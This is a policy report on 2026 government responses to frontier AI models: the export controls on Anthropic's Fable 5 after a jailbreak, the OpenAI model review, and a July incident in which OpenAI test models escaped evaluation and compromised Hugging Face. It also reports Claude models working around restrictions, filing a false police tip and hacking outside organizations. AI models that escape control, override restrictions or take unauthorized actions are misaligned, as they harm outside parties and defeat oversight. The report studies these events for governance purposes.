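At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) appeared the same day. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

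Commerce did not publish the letter, so outsiders had to infer its legal basis. They agreed that the statute was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which companies need a license to send certain goods and technologies abroad. Sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". The department normally writes general rules about what needs a license, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs one for a particular activity. Such an "is informed" letter can take effect as soon as it arrives.

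Commerce has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The models had not needed an export license before. A year earlier, Commerce had moved to scrap Biden's export rule for AI models, saying it would have stifled innovation.

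The letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It got the model to help with some cybersecurity tasks that it was supposed to refuse. Officials feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies could misuse the models. By the administration's account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls after Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)).

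This was the fastest binding action by any government against a frontier model, a week faster than Italy's block of DeepSeek. It also shows a limit of testing before release. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards, and the company acknowledged at launch that some jailbreaks would probably be found. One turned up within days.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find without one. In its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the administration has published no evidence against it.

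A defender of the order could reply that the leaked behavior mattered less than the abilities of the underlying model. Fable 5 shares that model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use, so a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is more alarming than the same flaw in a weaker model's. This is a reasonable ground for an investigation but a weaker one for an immediate worldwide ban, because nobody had found what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

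Anthropic also objected to the standard used to justify the recall. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that recalling models over one narrow failure would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### The suspicion of political leverage

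Just Security reported that some observers suspected the administration of using the export controls to punish Anthropic or force it to cooperate, and noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will.

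The evidence on motive is mixed. Concern about Anthropic's models began before the June dispute and was shared by people other than the officials who had clashed with the company. People familiar with the April meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the Pentagon. Amazon, an early Project Glasswing partner, found the jailbreak, so the administration did not invent it. Less than two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit a model of similar ability, but did not order it to.

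Whatever the motive, the controls gave the government leverage. It obtained promises about models that Anthropic had not yet built, as well as a repair of the fault that Amazon had found.

### The terms of the settlement

The two sides negotiated daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organizations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, as it had been before.

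In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, lend them staff during testing, and set aside computing power for government research.

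Anthropic also repaired the fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for forbidden requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. As a side effect, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, found both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the ban extraordinarily strong.

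The dispute showed that companies and governments have no agreed way, in law or otherwise, to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one. Their proposal would score each technique on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's description, the June jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. An agreed score would not have forced Commerce to act differently, but the two sides could have argued about the score and not just about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

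### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved partners

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Anthropic order. In late June, two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked the company to give the model only to a small set of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

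OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. About 20 organizations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI gave the government the customers' names, and officials gave feedback on them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. The company had complied because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a general release.

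CAISI tested the model over the following days, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration no longer objected to a wide launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, but did not say what they were. He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). His remark about the changes is some evidence that the delay, which OpenAI had not wanted, improved the product.

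A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). This is legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait, but it is harder to accept as a description of what happened, because OpenAI could see the risk of refusing without a formal threat. When the White House made its request, Anthropic's best models were offline under a government order, and reports suggested that Amodei had earlier refused to withdraw one of them voluntarily.

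Officials did not always keep to the White House's wording either. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" was accurate in that case, because Commerce had imposed a license requirement that only it could remove. But to critics, the two episodes together looked like licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

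### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to replace this improvisation with a standard procedure by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August the administration met leading technology companies at the White House. Details that emerged afterwards showed that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

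Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, had written to the administration on 3 August to ask how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which laws they rely on, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They requested a reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been genuine, but their main argument was that customers who can lose an American model without notice may choose a Chinese one. The share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June order, though other factors may have contributed. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers were also worried, calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

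A coalition of groups from the left and right added to Democrats' pressure for publication by asking for the text in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers mostly had not. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). It also agreed that month to produce more. Around the start of November, The Information reported that the National Cyber Director's office had since declined to hand over key documents (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

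Meanwhile, the framework was in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 33 days after the deadline. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and stressed that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

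Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) calls this less reassuring than it sounds, because the release did not need government approval. GPT-5.6, the less dangerous model, had gone through many changes and a public delay. OpenAI may have prepared Astra better, since it chose to slow the release for more safety testing, or the formal review may have been less demanding than the improvised one. It is impossible to tell which without the framework and the test results, and both are secret.

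### Speed against law, openness and equal treatment

The administration has a serious case for acting as it did. Rules that take a year to write come too late once the public has a dangerous ability, and in June 2026 the framework was still seven weeks from completion. Officials used the power they had and lifted the restrictions within 18 days. They interfered with OpenAI's launch for less than two weeks. No one has shown that either company suffered lasting commercial damage. Trump's officials can also say that, while Congress passed nothing, they built the voluntary system within four months of the Mythos announcement.

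The legal basis for the June order is less secure. Six days after it, two House members from each party, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had both written AI bills, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked whether Commerce had treated the models as an "emerging technology" (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). If so, the statute calls for consultation between agencies and public notice, which a letter sent on a Friday evening can hardly have satisfied. They also asked about the regulation behind the "is informed" letter, which concerns exports that might help foreign military intelligence. If Commerce relied on that regulation, it needed facts showing such a risk, and it is difficult to see how those facts could cover every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign engineers. Commerce lifted the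 controls before any court is known to have ruled on these points, so it could issue a similar order again.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the review procedure. Publishing a benchmark would help developers train their models to the test and might teach attackers something, and companies need to protect trade secrets. These concerns don't apply to how long a review may take, who makes the decision, what evidence a company can offer or where it can appeal. The senators suggested a similar division when they asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

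The most troubling part of the record is the unequal treatment of companies. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models over behavior that Anthropic's tests also found in rival models, but it did not restrict those rivals. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. The difference may reflect how well each company had cooperated, but a review is no longer voluntary if companies that decline can expect harsher treatment. The exemption for cheap open models makes sense for small developers, who could not keep a team in Washington for two weeks, but open models are also the kind that no government can recall after release.

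The government could have acted just as quickly without most of this. Italy's privacy regulator can issue urgent orders, which lapse unless its board ratifies them. An American statute could similarly let Commerce block a model at once, but require it to give the company its reasons and justify the order to a judge within a few weeks. The government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June under such a rule, but it would have had to explain why it left GPT-5.5 on the market.

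## The July 2026 OpenAI test incident and the official response

The American interventions of June 2026 concerned models that companies were releasing, but in July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation reached the internet without permission and compromised systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, on general release since 9 July. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

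### Eight weeks inside OpenAI

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which AI model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI supplied the answer on 21 July. The company's own records go back much further:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before 21 July |
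|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models first reach the internet without permission | 56 |
| Late May | An internal team notices unauthorized internet access | 51 to 56 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue | 24 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then resumes evaluations | 16 |
| 11 July | Models break into Hugging Face's servers | 10 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
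| 19 July | A new alert starts a wider investigation | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack | 1 |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. For 54 of the 56 days, OpenAI either had not noticed the problem or had not understood how serious it was. It then traced the attack and announced its role in two days. No government had an attack to investigate until Hugging Face went to the police, and the public did not know whose models were behind it until 21 July.

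Better use of existing tools would have shortened the delay. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI refined its monitoring after studying the incident. People also failed to pass on what they knew, so the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

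### Letters before subpoenas

Members of Congress proposed a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act within two days of OpenAI's statement, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Demands that OpenAI had to obey took longer:

| Date in 2026 | Institution | Action | Binding | Days since 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | House cybersecurity subcommittee | Leaders request a briefing | No | 10 |
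| 10 August | Representative Greg Casar | Sends OpenAI questions | No | 20 |
| 24 to 26 August | Alabama attorney general | Subpoenas OpenAI | Yes | 34 to 36 |
| By 26 August | European Commission | Questions more than 30 AI companies | Yes | 36 at most |
| By 14 October | European Commission | Questions OpenAI and Anthropic after their incidents | Yes | 85 at most |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission | Confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | About 85 |

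In a letter they published on 3 August, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, wrote that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the activity in real time (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). They were right about the main failure, but their request for a briefing did not oblige OpenAI to give one.

OpenAI sent Casar, a Texas Democrat, a written answer on 31 August, 21 days after he asked. The answer relied heavily on published material, and OpenAI did not release the activity logs he had requested. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. OpenAI had not told him how often an internal model had exceeded its limits in the past year, or how many of those cases it had disclosed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an eight-week delay is unusual.

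Casar also objected to the limits on the outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI gave their investigators six days of supervised access and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not check what happened in May, so the early part of the timeline depends mainly on OpenAI's account.

Alabama's subpoena is the earliest binding American demand with a known date. Axios reported that other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may have acted earlier. It began its inquiry during the summer but confirmed the subpoenas only in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Alabama and the FTC both used existing powers.

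### The European Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before going public, officials said in a Reuters report by Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had connected its models to Hugging Face only on 20 July, so the Commission probably learned of that connection no more than a day before the public did. A month after those officials spoke, OpenAI's reply to Casar did not name any government agency that it had informed.

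Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked three outside organizations during tests. Three days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission first used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a 26 August report (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered subjects such as security and outside testing. They have legal force because companies can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare explains.

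Both companies had also volunteered documents about their incidents. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the European Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

As of 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's statement, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter expected proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Some of the wait is understandable, because OpenAI did not publish its technical findings until 26 August and the Commission needs evidence that will survive a challenge in court. But an investigation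 is only the start of the process that could lead to a fine, and OpenAI has released two flagship models since the incident.

### Pauses and late disclosures

The companies could act without waiting for evidence or legal authority. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment. The company later deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had attacked Hugging Face.

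On 18 August, 28 days after admitting its role, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Responders to the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity. This rule would have barred staff from leaving an evaluation running after a severe alert just because they saw no need to stop it.

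OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August changes had evidently not prevented another escape, but this time the company stopped work. No government is known to have ordered either pause, and OpenAI decided when each one ended.

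A company can act quickly only on problems it notices, and it may choose not to tell even the victims. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

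In one of those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Although the police had received the tip directly, they depended on Anthropic to explain where it came from.

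OpenAI was also slow to disclose an incident from the spring, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German-language wiki. The company confirmed it on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer and autumn.

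### When there is no release date

A lag from release can be calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the prototype, and the Sol figure is misleading. The House letter came 22 days after Sol's general release, which suggests a fairly prompt reaction to a new product, but OpenAI's models had first reached the internet 44 days before that release.

Counting from disclosure, on the other hand, can leave out much of the lag. Alabama's subpoena came 34 to 36 days after OpenAI's statement, but 90 to 92 days after the first unauthorized internet access. About three-fifths of the longer interval had passed before the public knew that OpenAI was involved. For an internal model, it is therefore best to give three dates: when the behavior began, when the company noticed it, and when outsiders learned of it. The first two usually come from the company's own logs, and incidents that nobody discloses are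 missing from the record entirely.

### Rules that reach internal models

California's SB 53 covers some internal use through the confidential risk summaries that large developers send the state. An incident report must also include whether the incident involved internal use, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). But the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, so OpenAI did not have to file a report.

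In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Goryachev, it proposed monitoring frontier models during training and evaluation and strengthening cybersecurity throughout their development. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project wanted broader disclosure duties, because the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had promised a reporting framework, but participation would be voluntary.

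Ordinary criminal law may not fill the gap either. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins said that computer-hacking offenses require a person to knowingly break in. OpenAI had given its models a hacking exercise, but nobody there is known to have told them to attack Hugging Face.

The EU has the broadest rule, Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A prompt report might have warned officials weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

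OpenAI reported the wiki incident, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU's code of practice are for security breaches and serious harm, and that agents filling a wiki with messages fit neither category neatly. This gap weakens the code as a warning system, because strange but harmless behavior can be the earliest sign of something worse.

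### The EU's research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over either company's tests, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of an AI model before it goes on the market or into service. But the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

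Both sides have a reasonable case. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on when something goes on the market. Under that reading, a prototype that never becomes a product may stay exempt. But a duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model would be much weaker if it began only after testing, because a dangerous model might already have escaped by then.

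Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI risks, argues that using a system inside a company can count as putting it into service. On that reading, the Act would more easily cover Anthropic's cases from everyday internal use than those from its tests. The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was still evaluating the prototype.

OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release when the models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If that release included the EU, the exemption's wording seems not to cover it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards that it did not sell. The Commission may not need to settle that point. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

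Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its strongest remedies are poorly suited to internal models. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but the prototype was never on sale and OpenAI has already shut it down. A fine of up to 3% of yearly sales would punish the company without making its next test safer. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators might instead require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it fixes the problem. Anthropic imposed a similar limit on its own evaluations in October.

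## How long the responses took and what made them faster

The fastest binding response to a frontier model took 3 days. The slowest that has taken effect, California's SB 53, took 1,128 days from ChatGPT's release, and Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. The table gives the days since each trigger in brackets. A response counts as binding only once a company had to obey it, so Biden's executive order appears under the survey that Commerce sent to developers 88 days after he signed it.

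| Case | Trigger | First response | First binding response | Enforceable | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Release, 30 November 2022 | Order, 30 March 2023 (120) | Same order (120) | At once | Lifted after 29 days |
| China, chatbots | ChatGPT's release | Draft rules, 11 April 2023 (132) | Final rules, 15 August 2023 (258) | At once | In force |
| US, Biden's order | ChatGPT's release | White House meeting, May 2023 (152 to 182) | Survey, 26 January 2024 (422) | At once | Order revoked after 448 days |
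| Britain, testing | ChatGPT's release | Taskforce, 24 April 2023 (145) | None | | Institute operating |
| EU, general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 (196) | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 (976) | 2 August 2026 (1,341) | In force |
| California, SB 53 | ChatGPT's release | SB 1047 introduced, 7 February 2024 (434) | 1 January 2026 (1,128) | At once | In force |
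| US Congress | ChatGPT's release | Hearing, 16 May 2023 (167) | None (1,465 so far) | | Bills pending |
| Italy, DeepSeek | R1's release, 20 January 2025 | Questions, 28 January (8) | Block, 30 January (10) | At once | In place in March 2026 |
| EU, nudification | Grok images, about 1 January 2026 | Investigation of X, 26 January (25) | Ban, 2 December (335) | At once | In force |
| US, Mythos Preview | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | Briefing for banks, 7 April (0) | None; review is voluntary | | Review in use |
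| US, Fable 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Export controls, 12 June (3) | Same order (3) | At once | Lifted after 18 days |
| US, GPT-5.6 | Preview, 26 June 2026 | Request, by 25 June (before release) | None | | Objection dropped on 7 July |
| OpenAI test incident | Disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Bill proposed (2 at most) | Alabama subpoena, 24 to 26 August (34 to 36) | At once | Inquiries continue |

The EU row starts with Parliament's position because officials must have drafted the Council's text of 6 December 2022 before ChatGPT appeared.

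### Lags by type of response

Grouping the responses by type requires a few more cases from the same record, such as the New York and Illinois laws. The lag for a statute is measured to the day it became law, which means entry into force in the EU and signature in the United States.

| Type | Responses counted | Range in days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on a product | Fable 5; Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia; DeepSeek and ChatGPT in Italy | 3 to 120 | 10 |
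| Inquiry or demand for information | Italy on DeepSeek; Britain, California and the EU on Grok; Alabama on OpenAI | 8 to 36 | 13 |
| Briefing, hearing, letter, request or voluntary commitment | GPT-5.6 request; Mythos briefing; House letter to OpenAI; Senate hearing; White House commitments | Before release to 233 | 10 |
| Executive order | 14409 and 14110 | 56 to 334 | 195 |
| Administrative rules | China | 258 | 258 |
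| New testing institute | Ten institutes | 336 to 1,091 | 626 |
| Statute on sexual images | EU ban; Take It Down Act | 207 to 596 | About 395 |
| Frontier AI statute | EU, California, New York, Illinois | 610 to 1,314 | About 1,075 |

Governments took no longer to restrict a product than to write a letter about it, but they took about a hundred times as long to pass a frontier AI statute.

The median for restrictions is fairly stable, staying at 10 days even if Italy's ChatGPT lag is measured from the data breach instead of the release. There are only two executive orders, so their median is the midpoint of the two lags. The last group leaves out Congress, whose effort is unfinished. Counting that effort as longer than all four completed ones would raise the group's median to 1,115 days. The inquiries leave out the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas and the European Commission's information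 requests, whose exact dates are not public.

### Compared with ordinary lawmaking

American agencies usually need more than a year to write an important rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance in the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Some agencies first announce that they are considering a rule and ask for comments. Economically significant rules with that step took 4.4 years on average, about twice as long as rules without it, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*.

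The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median rulemaking time of only 13 months and attributes the longest delays to particular agencies. The workplace safety agency issued just four rules in the period studied, and they took a decade on average. Agencies can sometimes move faster by finding good cause to issue a rule without first asking for comments, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce did not do this for its permanent reporting system for AI developers.

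By the Cato Institute's measure, Commerce was not slow after it proposed that system. The repeal of Biden's order came 131 days after the proposal, about a third of the institute's 13-month median. The more consequential delay was the 317 days Commerce took to publish the proposal. Biden's order lasted about half as long as Public Citizen's average for an economically significant rule, so an agency that began such a rule on the day he signed the order would probably not have finished before the repeal.

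EU laws passed between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, and 39 months if they needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) reports that Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading. The AI Act passed at first reading but took 1,198 days, or about 39 months, from proposal to entry into force. The Digital Omnibus took 250 days, about half the first-reading average.

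The AI Act looks less slow when counted from ChatGPT's release. The EU put its rules for general-purpose models into law within 20 months, though a bill was already under discussion when ChatGPT came out. International standards often take longer than laws. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes an AI risk management standard that took four to five years. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called that far too long. The EU's code of practice, by comparison, took 283 days.

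Most of the completed responses were faster than usual for their type. China took only 126 days to turn draft rules into binding ones. The AI Act is the main exception, if counted from the Commission's proposal. Congress's delay is not historically unusual, since it first regulated civil aviation in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

### What the federal mapping study measured

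A September 2026 study by Hung and colleagues includes a few figures on how long federal AI provisions take to become law, but its main purpose was to find out which risks and industries those provisions cover.

The researchers selected 684 US federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document from 1 (no mention) to 3 (detailed coverage) on 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. The team chose this model after comparing several with human experts, but that test covered only six documents, which is small for the number of scores the model then assigned.

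They then compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5:

gap = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents on the risk that mention the sector

For example, the experts rated finance 5, or extremely vulnerable, for fraud and manipulation, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mentioned finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest overall gap of any sector. The dangers most relevant to frontier models also received little detail. Of the 684 documents, 123 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities and 40 covered them in detail. Only 10 covered in detail the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

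On timing, Hung and colleagues report that several enacted provisions took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and they give three examples:

| Provision | Days from proposal to enactment |
|---|---|
| Research fellowships at the National Weather Service | 664 |
| AI training for government purchasing staff | 445 |
| Part of a law against human trafficking | 435 |

These are examples of long delays, and the study gives no average. None of the three provisions regulates frontier models. The Take It Down Act took 335 days from introduction to signature, which was faster than all three, but that does not show it was faster than a typical federal AI law.

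AGORA also leaves out most general laws that do not mention AI. Commerce used such a law against Fable 5, and the Federal Trade Commission used another against OpenAI and Anthropic. The fastest binding federal responses therefore relied on powers that the study was not designed to measure.

### Existing powers and a single decision-maker

The next table shows which of five possible causes of speed were present for each of nine responses. Some entries are debatable. For instance, Biden's order had no legal deadline, but a summit was approaching.

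| Response | Days | Existing powers | One official or agency decides | Visible harm or threat | Deadline | Earlier text to build on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 controls | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek block | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | 56 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Italy's ChatGPT order | 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU nudification ban | 207 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
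| China's measures | 258 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | 334 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU general-purpose rules | 610 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | 1,034 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In the four fastest cases, an official or agency used existing powers and did not need a legislature's vote. These two conditions usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. China is a partial test, because seven agencies jointly issued its measures under existing laws. The agencies took longer than any of the four, but they were also writing general rules rather than an order to one company.

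Commerce moved quickly in June 2026 mainly because it used existing powers. It did not have to set out its case in writing before issuing its order, and Anthropic said that day that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Commerce also did not need a precedent, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

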